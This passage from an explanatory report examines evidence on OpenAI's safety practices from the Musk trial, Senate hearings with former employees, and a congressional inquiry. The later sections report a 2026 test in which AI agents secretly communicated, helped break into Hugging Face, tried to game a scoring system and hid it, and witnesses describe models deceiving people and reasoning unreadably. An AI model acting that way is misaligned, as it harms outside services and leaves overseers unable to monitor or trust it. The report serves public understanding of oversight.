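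Some of his testimony was critical of Musk. He said he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur but that Musk's push for a controlling stake in OpenAI "just felt aggressive to me".

Sutskever could have told the jury whether the superalignment team, which he led with Jan Leike, received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Neither Bloomberg nor Ortutay and O'Brien report any testimony from him on this, so Leike's unsworn complaint of May 2024 remains the best-known evidence from inside the team.

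### Campbell on the two safety teams

Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury on 7 May that the company had changed from a research organisation into one focused on products. By 2024 she belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of the world's AI capability.

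OpenAI closed both of its long-term safety teams in 2024. Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell learned at the end of the year that both would close, but OpenAI had already disbanded the superalignment team in May, when Leike and Sutskever left. OpenAI let members of Campbell's team look for other jobs in the company, but about half left instead, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, and she left too.

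She saw the closure of her own team and the departures from it firsthand, and could say what she and her colleagues had stopped working on. Her testimony is less useful on whether OpenAI stopped that work altogether, because other departments could have taken some of it over. TechCrunch notes that OpenAI publishes a safety framework and evaluations of its models, and that the company declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI.

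Under cross-examination, Campbell made several concessions:

- **Money.** She accepted that OpenAI probably needed a lot of funding to build AGI. But she said that the computing power it used for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also said that building a superintelligent model without proper safety measures would not fit the mission she had joined for.
- **The letter for Altman's return.** She had signed it. She said that she feared OpenAI would otherwise disintegrate and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.
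- **xAI.** She agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, in what she called her "speculative opinion".

Her reason for signing the letter is believable because she also criticised what followed Altman's return, telling the jury that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Her opinion of xAI embarrassed Musk, whose lawyers had called her as a witness, but it is weak evidence because she had not worked there. Devin Kim, who had worked at xAI, sued the company a month later. The allegations in that lawsuit are consistent with her guess, but no court has tested them.

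### The India test and the GPT-4 Turbo review

The most specific safety testimony concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. In 2023, OpenAI described it as a joint body with Microsoft that had to approve either company's deployment of sufficiently capable models. Two separate but easily confused episodes came up at the trial.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, months before OpenAI released the model to the public. Campbell testified that this happened before the DSB had evaluated it. She said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow the process with more powerful models. She didn't claim that this model was especially dangerous.

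The story had first become public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had gone ahead without the DSB's approval. Microsoft denied this and then reversed itself, as Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, reminded Altman in a letter. The lawmakers relied on press reports, so their letter doesn't independently confirm what happened. Microsoft's reversal is much better evidence, because the company admitted something it had just denied and had good reason to keep denying.

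It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test beforehand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an employee told a director about the missing approval in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. TechCrunch lists the India test among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. Accounts of Campbell's testimony don't cover how she learned of the missing review or mention any DSB minutes or approval form. Those records could show when the DSB first considered the model and who asked it to.

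The second episode, about a year later, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced ten days before the directors signed Altman's dismissal. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go to the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

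Peters doesn't name the model. But Sutskever's memo had a section on the same disagreement, and Eddy called it "the Turbo matter" when she questioned him about it.

Murati took part in both conversations, so she witnessed the contradiction directly, and the screenshots she gave Sutskever are evidence from the time that offers some support for her account. But she could not observe whether Altman was lying or had misunderstood his lawyers. Testimony from Kwon about what he had told Altman would help show which it was, and a message between the two men from before Altman spoke to Murati would be stronger evidence. The reports of the trial describe no such testimony or message.

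Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony supports the assumption that Altman made the false statement, but she said that the review did take place.

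Schizer charged $1,500 an hour to give an opinion on how nonprofits should behave, and he estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. His answer isn't evidence that anyone skipped the review, but it helps explain why the episode might matter even though the model went through the DSB. A board can't oversee its safety process if it gets false information about it.

Business Insider reported that McCauley said Altman had made the false claim about the legal department before GPT-4 Turbo's "launch in India". But the test in India used an early GPT-4, about a year before Turbo came out. Either McCauley or the reporter confused the two episodes, and the transcript should show which.

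### Altman's answers

Molo began his cross-examination of Altman on 12 May by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Molo asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, and Altman said he had heard people say that. He disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest.

Molo told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had said he could not be trusted, DW reported. The seven were not all independent witnesses to the same events, because Sutskever had relied on Murati, and the directors had relied on both.

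On safety, Altman mainly argued that OpenAI had needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also said that the founders had never wanted one person to control AGI, and that Musk had suggested passing control of OpenAI to his children. This was an effective reply to Musk, but it did not address what Murati had said.

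Axios, Bloomberg, and Ortutay and O'Brien report no specific statement by Altman about the India test or what the legal department had told him. Molo may not have asked. Any answers would be worth looking for first in the full transcript, because a general claim to be honest does little to rebut a colleague's detailed account of one conversation.

### Musk's own answers about safety

Musk, the first witness, presented himself as the person in the case who cared most about safety. He said that people who build AGI should not need to produce financial returns, and claimed that profit makes an AI company unsafe. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that he then had to acknowledge that xAI was a for-profit company, so his argument applied to his own company too.

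OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk answered that the company couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. Savitt then asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the report on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, and Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes similar reports, which it calls model cards.

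Savitt also confronted Musk about calling members of OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. When Savitt suggested that xAI had trained its chatbot, Grok, on racist and sexist material, Musk said that reading such material doesn't make the reader racist or sexist.

These answers damaged Musk's claim to be a champion of safety, but they provide almost no evidence of whether OpenAI's procedures worked. Musk had left the board in 2018, years before the events that Murati and Campbell described, and he evidently hadn't studied how the company tested its models.

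### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory because the remaining claims were for a judge to decide. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and issued a written order on 20 May.

The jurors found that Musk had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains that, under the verdict form, these findings meant they should not go on to decide whether OpenAI had broken the trust or unjustly enriched itself.

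The deadlines differed by claim. Devtake lists them as 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, exactly three and two years before Musk sued in federal court, and 14 November 2021, three years before he amended his complaint to add Microsoft. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before these dates, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

Every safety episode in the testimony happened after the latest of the deadlines. Microsoft ran the India test in late 2022, the board dismissed Altman in 2023, and OpenAI closed Campbell's team in 2024. A juror could therefore have found that Musk should have sued sooner, whether or not they believed Murati and Campbell.

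Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, although no jury had found that they stole one. Savitt called the lawsuit an after-the-fact contrivance, but the jurors were not asked whether it was. Even a decision on the merits might have left the safety testimony unresolved, because Musk could have won on the basis of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft, without any finding about the DSB.

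Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but he couldn't normally do so while other claims in the case were pending. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. As of 10 August, according to Mondaq, she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. An appeal that xAI filed at the Ninth Circuit concerns a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

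The use of an advisory jury, which is rare, could complicate Musk's appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The appeal judges would therefore examine Gonzalez Rogers's decision. If they disagreed with her about the deadlines, the case could return to Oakland, and a court might then have to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

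The remaining claims are mostly about competition, such as whether OpenAI and Microsoft unfairly restricted investors and access to computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about them, and in July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. These claims are unlikely to produce much more testimony about safety reviews.

### The testimony claim by claim

| Claim | Witness | Direct knowledge? | Supporting document | OpenAI's reply | What remains disputed or unknown |
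|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the DSB reviewed it | Campbell (live) | Unclear; she worked at OpenAI but may have heard it from others | No DSB record reported; Microsoft reversed its denial in 2024 | None reported from the trial | Who at OpenAI knew, and whether Altman hid it from the directors |
| Altman misstated the legal department's view on a DSB review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati (video) | Yes, she spoke to both Altman and Kwon | Her screenshots in Sutskever's memo | Altman says he is honest; no specific answer reported | Whether he lied or misunderstood |
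| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a DSB review | None; Molo asked Schizer (live) to assume it | No | None reported | None reported | Murati says the review took place |
| Altman kept the board poorly informed, including about ChatGPT's launch | Toner and McCauley (both video); Zilis | Yes, as directors | The board's public statement, which gives no examples | Altman rejects the description of him as dishonest | Whether he meant to mislead the board |
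| Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" | Sutskever (live) | Partly; much of it came from Murati | The 52-page memo | Its lawyer stressed how little Sutskever had checked | Most of the individual incidents |
| OpenAI closed two long-term safety teams, and about half of one left | Campbell (live) | Yes, for her own team | None reported | It offered staff the chance to find other jobs | How much of the work continued elsewhere |
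| xAI's approach to safety is probably worse than OpenAI's | Campbell (live) | No, she called it speculative | None reported | Its own lawyers drew out the answer | No witness compared the two companies' tests in detail |
| OpenAI cannot be safe because it seeks profit | Musk (live) | No, he knew little about its procedures | None reported | It needed the money to build safe AI, and Musk had wanted control himself | Whether commercial pressure changed particular safety decisions |

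## Former employees as witnesses before Congress

A congressional committee can ask a former employee directly whether a company's safety work is good enough, a question the judge in Musk's trial tried to keep from the jury. The witness can also repeat what colleagues told her, make predictions and recommend laws. But the company normally has no lawyer in the room to challenge her answers.

### How an insider comes to testify

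The process usually starts in private, when an employee or her lawyer contacts a committee's staff, or the staff approach someone who has resigned publicly or signed an open letter. The staff interview her, ask for documents and judge whether she would make a good witness. She is often not under oath, but lying to a committee's investigators can still be a crime. Unlike the SEC, Congress has no general legal duty to keep a source's name secret, so she should agree with the staff on who will see her name and documents before she hands anything over.

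A committee invites a former employee to testify or, less often, issues a subpoena. Senate rules generally require witnesses to submit a written statement at least a day before the hearing. Witnesses usually read a short version aloud, and the full text goes into the record. Some committees swear in their witnesses. Members then take turns asking questions, often for five minutes each.

After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions. Meta (2024) took eleven weeks to answer those from a January 2024 hearing on child exploitation. Readers often overlook these answers, although they can be longer than the testimony. *Hidden Harms* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026), the official record of a 2025 hearing about Meta, has 13 pages of prepared statements from two witnesses and 37 pages of their written answers.

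### What protects a witness

Testifying does not by itself protect a witness from prosecution. If she admits to taking files illegally, she gives prosecutors evidence against her. She can invoke the Fifth Amendment to avoid incriminating herself. The committee can then seek, by a two-thirds vote, a court order that compels her to answer but bars prosecutors from using her answers, or evidence derived from them, against her. They can still charge her based on independent evidence, or for perjury.

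A former employee who testifies before Congress has good protection against a defamation suit over relevant testimony, but she can lose that protection if she repeats the accusation to a reporter outside the hearing.

Employees who testify before Congress have patchy protection against dismissal. Federal criminal law forbids threatening witnesses to stop them from testifying, but its provision on retaliation against a person's livelihood covers information given to law enforcement officers, which probably excludes testimony to a Senate committee. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to Congress, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers testimony before "any public body" holding a hearing, which seems to include a Senate committee. Neither law protects a witness who doesn't suspect lawbreaking, though the AI Whistleblower Protection Act could.

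The hardest question for former employees who testify voluntarily is whether they are breaching a contract, because there is little case law on telling a committee about conduct that was dangerous but legal. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 probably covers a confidential briefing of Senate staff about suspected lawbreaking, but it does not cover testimony at a public hearing.

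A private contract does not excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena, so a former employee who receives one is in a stronger position. Some willing witnesses therefore ask the committee for a "friendly" subpoena.

| | Voluntary appearance | Subpoenaed appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Can she stay away? | Yes | No, she risks prosecution for contempt |
| Can she decline a question? | Yes | Only on a valid ground, such as the Fifth Amendment |
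| Can the company sue her for breach of confidentiality? | Possibly; the law is unsettled | It would struggle to, if she kept to what the committee asked |
| Can she reveal trade secrets in public? | Risky | Safer, but she should ask for a closed session |
| Can prosecutors use her answers against her? | Yes | Yes, unless a court has granted immunity |

### The hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, four insiders testified to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office. The two senators had already drafted a framework for AI legislation.

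The witnesses were William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. They appear to have come voluntarily. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) shows that all four took an oath. None of the companies had a representative on the panel.

### Saunders on testing and theft

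Saunders spent three years on what became OpenAI's superalignment team and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He told Blumenthal that this happened because the company often gave customers a release date and only then worked out how much safety testing it could do, and that office politics influenced that decision.

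Saunders was well placed to see how OpenAI set its priorities, but he named no model whose tests it had cut short. His one example of a dangerous ability was that o1, a model OpenAI announced seven months after he left, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published this finding, so its tests had detected the ability. Saunders's warning that they might miss the next dangerous ability was an inference.

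He was more specific about theft, saying there had been "long periods of time" when security holes would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. He added that OpenAI resisted security measures that would slow its researchers down. The five unnamed people who later described weak internal security before ChatGPT's launch gave a similar account, though possibly of a different period.

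The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* reports that OpenAI had said there were "no shortcuts in our safety process" and that it had tested extensively. OpenAI was apparently responding to a Washington Post report that it had tested another model, GPT-4o, in a single week, rather than to Saunders's testimony. Its denial also doesn't address his main complaint, because a company can run every planned test and still allow too little time for them. However, OpenAI had recently taken two steps relevant to his complaint, giving its Safety and Security Committee more power and agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine new models before release.

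OpenAI does not appear to have replied to his claim about theft, although it defended its security when the later reports appeared.

### His forecast

Saunders wrote that it was "plausible" someone could build AGI, as OpenAI defines it, "in as little as three years". At the end of the hearing he put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, but said it would probably take longer. The Decoder and TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reported the three-year figure without the 10%, which makes him sound more confident than he was.

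He supported the forecast by saying that OpenAI's new system had won a gold medal in an international programming contest he had trained for in high school. He did not mention that, according to OpenAI, a specially trained version of o1 reached the gold standard only when it could submit 10,000 answers per problem. Under the contest's normal limit of 50, it finished around the middle of the field.

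His three-year forecast runs until September 2027, so it is too early to judge. OpenAI's models reached a gold-medal score within the normal limits in August 2025. A month earlier, the company had released an agent with its strictest biological safeguards because it could not rule out that the agent would help a novice cause serious harm. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a small example of the autonomous cyberattacks he had warned about.

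No system had clearly met OpenAI's definition of AGI by early December 2026, and there had been no catastrophe. Nine more months without the event would not refute a forecast that gave it a one-in-ten chance. Progress since 2024 has made his timetable look more reasonable.

The other witnesses did not all share his focus on AGI. Mitchell said she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and suggested building models for particular tasks. Harris thought the date AGI would arrive hardly mattered for lawmaking, because the laws he wanted for deepfakes and biased software were largely the ones his colleagues wanted for AGI.

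### Toner on incentives and the board

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) describes companies that need billions of dollars from investors and must beat their rivals to market, but have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Toner argues that in some of them the launch date determines how much safety work gets done. She writes that her time on OpenAI's board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

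When Blumenthal asked Toner what she had in mind, she gave two examples that the press had already reported. One was Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which Rosie Campbell later described at Musk's trial. The other was OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o a day before a Google event. Insiders complained after the launch that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments. Toner had left the board six months before that launch.

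She told Hawley that she would answer as fully as she could without breaching her confidentiality obligations. Her caution probably made the testimony less informative, since a former director could have described what the board learned about the India test and when. A subpoena might have allowed her to say more.

Toner's answers were fairer to OpenAI than her prepared text suggests. Hawley read Sam Altman's earlier assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and brings in outside experts before release. Toner said that could be an accurate description of the company's activities, but that the question was "how much is enough". When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said it depended on how quickly its research advanced.

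### Mitchell on Google and Harris on Meta

In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) said that Google promoted people for launching things: "You're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist." She and her colleagues got around this by inventing model cards, which they could launch. These short reports describe a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. Her testimony is persuasive first-hand evidence about Google's incentives, but she left in 2021, before ChatGPT started the race to release chatbots.

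Her argument that whistleblower protections are "virtually meaningless" because companies can easily disguise retaliation was weaker, and she presented it only as her understanding. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, already in force when she testified, makes retaliation harder to disguise.

Harris worked at Meta from 2018 to 2023 on its Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) told the senators that neither team still existed. When Meta broke up the Responsible AI team, it said that most members would move to generative AI and continue to work on preventing harm. The day after the hearing, Meta executive Nick Clegg told another Senate committee that around 40,000 people worked on the company's safety and security (Meta, 2024). Clegg wasn't answering Harris, and both claims can be true, because a company can employ thousands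 of content moderators but have no team that studies the risks of its AI models.

After leaving Meta, Harris helped draft bills in California. He said he had watched lobbyists arrive at the last minute and get legislators to replace "shall" with "may", which makes a requirement optional.

| Witness | Direct experience | Inference | Forecast | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | OpenAI set release dates before deciding on safety work; it left security holes open | Its tests may miss dangerous abilities | At least a 10% chance of catastrophically dangerous AI within about three years | Outside testing; a clear contact for whistleblowers; protection when no law is broken |
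| Toner | Two and a half years on OpenAI's board | Companies cannot weigh profit against the public interest on their own | Human-level AI within 10 to 20 years is a real possibility | Transparency rules, independent audits, clearer liability, whistleblower protection |
| Mitchell | Google rewarded launches over foresight | Companies keep ethics staff partly for show | None for AGI | Documentation of training data and foreseeable harms; research funding |
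| Harris | Meta's safety teams; lobbying in California | Voluntary restraint fails because a less careful rival benefits | Interactive deepfakes on a large scale | Licensing, liability and labels on AI-generated content |

### Two hearings about Meta in 2025

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta went to private arbitration over a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta while the case continued, but did not find that the book was false.

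She testified anyway on 9 April, before another Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by Hawley. She said that Facebook executives had developed censorship tools with Chinese officials and briefed them on AI. She linked the briefings to the Chinese military's use of Meta's AI model Llama. That link was an inference, since Meta released Llama more than five years after she left. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said that it did not operate its services in China.

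The arbitrator's order could not stop the Senate from holding a hearing, but it is less clear whether Meta could recover damages for what she told the senators. Hawley said the company had threatened to seek $50,000 for each breach of her agreement, and he made the attempt to silence her a theme of the hearing. The order also kept her from answering reporters' follow-up questions about her claims, so the public had to rely more on the senators' questions.

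Documents played a larger part in the hearing on 9 September 2025, when Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former Meta researchers, testified about children's safety in virtual reality. Senators had received internal papers in advance and quoted from them on the record. Marsha Blackburn, who chaired the hearing, read out an employee's message from 2017: "We have a child problem." Amy Klobuchar cited an employee's estimate that more than 80% of users in one virtual room were underage. Citing documents given to senators' offices, Blumenthal said that Meta's legal staff had altered or stopped research on teenagers and had once demanded the destruction of data about children whom users had solicited for sex.

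Chuck Grassley described Meta's alleged retaliation against Sattizahn. Meta had rated Sattizahn above expectations in March 2023. That October, he warned managers that the company was violating a children's privacy law, and Meta fired him six months later.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since 2022, including some on young people's safety. Meta's objection to the selection is reasonable, because the senators chose which passages to read. But the researchers' complaint was about what lawyers removed from the studies, which the number approved doesn't show. Meta could respond by publishing the study plans as they stood before and after legal review.

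Committee members have more legal protection than the witnesses who give them documents. The Constitution shields senators from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings, so they can read out a confidential memo that a witness could not safely publish. The hearing revealed little about Meta's AI models. Senator Klobuchar acknowledged that both researchers had left before the company's push into generative AI.

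### How well hearings test the evidence

Congressional hearings have no rule against hearsay, so Toner could repeat press reports, and Harris could pass on a remark by a friend of a friend, who avoided safety teams because their staff could never show results. Such stories may be true, but the oath only requires the witness to repeat them honestly.

Senators had five minutes each to question witnesses, and none asked Saunders when the security holes had existed, whom he had told, whether OpenAI had fixed them or whether he still held OpenAI equity. Company lawyers would have asked all of this early in a deposition.

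Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had left their companies over safety concerns, but Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its security policies and copied confidential documents. She said she had been raising concerns about race and gender inequity and about the firing of her colleague Timnit Gebru. The dispute doesn't undermine what she said about promotions, but senators should have heard about it before they judged her account of Google.

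Members also use hearings to promote bills. When Dick Durbin asked whether the government could regulate AI at all, Harris recommended the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. "I was hoping you would say that," Durbin replied. Klobuchar spent much of her time on her own bills about election deepfakes. All four witnesses wanted more regulation.

Another witness, Harris, came closest to cross-examining Mitchell, saying that her employer, Hugging Face, was still hosting versions of an image model trained on data that included images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell replied that she hadn't known and would follow it up. Committees could get more exchanges like this by inviting a company's safety staff to testify alongside its critics.

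### What happened to the recommendations

Several of the witnesses' proposals appeared in later bills, although Congress does not appear to have passed any of the federal ones listed here:

- Saunders, Toner and Mitchell wanted better whistleblower protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would provide it, but would not create the expert point of contact that Saunders requested.
- Saunders and Toner wanted outsiders to test or audit models. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, but does not require audits.
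- Toner and Harris wanted clearer liability. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act, also from September 2025, would let people sue over harmful AI systems as defective products.
- Harris supported two California bills on election deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the day of the hearing, and a federal judge later struck them down.

There is little evidence that the hearing caused any of this. Newsom's decision did not depend on it. Blumenthal and Hawley had already included liability and independent oversight in the framework they published a year earlier. The "Right to Warn" letter, which Saunders signed and later attached to his testimony, had criticised whistleblower laws in June 2024. At the 2025 hearing on Meta, Grassley said he had introduced the whistleblower bill after his oversight showed that technology companies tried to silence whistleblowers. He mentioned his August 2024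 letter to OpenAI, which he had sent six weeks before Saunders testified.

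## Letters, subpoenas and hearings that question the companies

Former employees can tell legislators only about the time they worked at a company. To learn about later events, legislators have to question the company itself, which may respond with a blog post, send a policy director or send no one.

### How Congress compels an answer

An inquiry usually begins with a letter in which a member of Congress asks questions and sets a deadline that has no legal force. Committee staff may then demand particular documents and tell the company to preserve anything relevant. A committee can also invite an executive to a hearing, but the executive can decline.

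If the company doesn't cooperate, a committee or subcommittee can then subpoena it, though an individual member can't. Many House chairs can sign a subpoena on their own, while some Senate committees require the senior minority member's consent or a vote. The subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether the country needs a new law, and an inquiry into AI safety should pass that test easily. Committees also claim they can disregard attorney-client privilege. If they are right, a committee could obtain an internal report on a dismissed employee that the employee's lawyers might never see.

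If the company still refuses, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to hold it in contempt. Either chamber can refer the case to the Justice Department, but prosecutors may decline to take it. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order compliance. It did this with Backpage, a classified advertising site that refused to hand over records on how it screened advertisements for sex. A subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage's chief executive in 2015, senators voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. In January 2017 the subcommittee used the documents to show that the site had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. An AI company could release several new models during a delay that long.

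### What a minority member can do

Members of the minority party can write letters, question witnesses and, in the House, call their own witnesses at committee hearings. They can also move to issue a subpoena and hope some of the majority vote with them. In July 2025 three Republicans on a House subcommittee joined Democrats to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

In the summer of 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, could press OpenAI only by letter. In the first letter, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) called for hearings and a full investigation of the Hugging Face attack, neither of which he could start himself. He asked for OpenAI's logs by 24 August. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company provided some of them a week late, but Casar wrote in his follow-up that it had failed to release the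 logs he had requested. He thought the reply did reveal serious security errors, including badly isolated test environments.

The risk of giving a false answer also depends on the sender's position. The federal law against false statements covers investigations that a committee or subcommittee has authorised. It probably doesn't cover a reply to a member writing on his own behalf. A company's lawyers may therefore check an answer to a committee chair more carefully than an answer to Casar.

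### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to communicate, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked, and some disguised what they had done, according to METR. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model it had not intended to release, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The company later said its models had also entered accounts on four other public services.

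### Senator Hawley's 16 questions

Josh Hawley had more power than Casar because he chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September with 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had continued the tests after seeing signs of rogue behaviour, and about every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) adds that he requested records of OpenAI's policies on such activity.

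Hawley objected to how little the outside reviewers could examine. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the internal model, which Hawley said was involved in 95% of the attack activity. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the reviewers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after 13 July. It adds that they did not review how OpenAI had investigated the attack.

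Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, but the METR assessment he cited did not establish when OpenAI found out. The New York Times later reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. A subpoena for the records of those warnings would be the most direct way to test his claim.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, according to ABC News. His reply doesn't address a complaint about what the report left out. That week, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, including rules on reporting incidents.

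Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, had already written to Altman on 31 July (Ogles, 2026). In a letter dated the same day as Hawley's, Blumenthal (2026) raised reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model, Astra, was harder to audit than earlier ones. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni pressed a closely related concern inside OpenAI until it dismissed them three weeks after Blumenthal's letter. Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered his questions or Hawley's by early December, though it may have replied privately.

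### The hearing without Altman

Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, a day before OpenAI's answers were due. He said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley does not appear to have then subpoenaed him.

The senators heard instead from people outside OpenAI. Chris Painter, METR's president, said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned that models were already knowingly deceiving people to pursue other goals. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people can't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers studying an OpenAI model the year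 before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully follow.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, described a future in which AI systems design their successors with less and less human supervision. He had left OpenAI more than two years before the attack, so he couldn't say from his own experience what its managers knew that July. None of the witnesses Liu names worked at OpenAI at the time.

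Much of the debate was about new laws. Hawley suggested that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that stricter American rules would help China. Gallego doubted that Beijing, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely there.

The table compares what OpenAI and METR had published by the end of August with what Hawley's inquiry had made public by the end of the hearing.

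| Question | Published by the end of August | Added by the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | More than 1,200 communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Painter testified to the same figures, and to about 10,000 launched |
| What was the attack for? | Mainly to understand the scoring system | The same explanation, in open session |
| When did OpenAI's managers find out about the misbehaviour? | METR did not determine this | An accusation by Hawley, but no new record |
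| What happened before 7 July and after 13 July? | Unauthorised message boards since May; OpenAI's systems still compromised after 13 July | A demand for a full list of incidents, with no public answer |
| How did the internal model behave when questioned? | The reviewers could not query it | A public complaint about the restriction |

The inquiry therefore added few facts about the attack, but it identified what was missing from the published reports in enough detail for another committee, or a lawyer in one of the suits against OpenAI, to ask for it. Mother Jones called the investigation "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lack of a subpoena gives its view some support.

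### New York City calls the companies in

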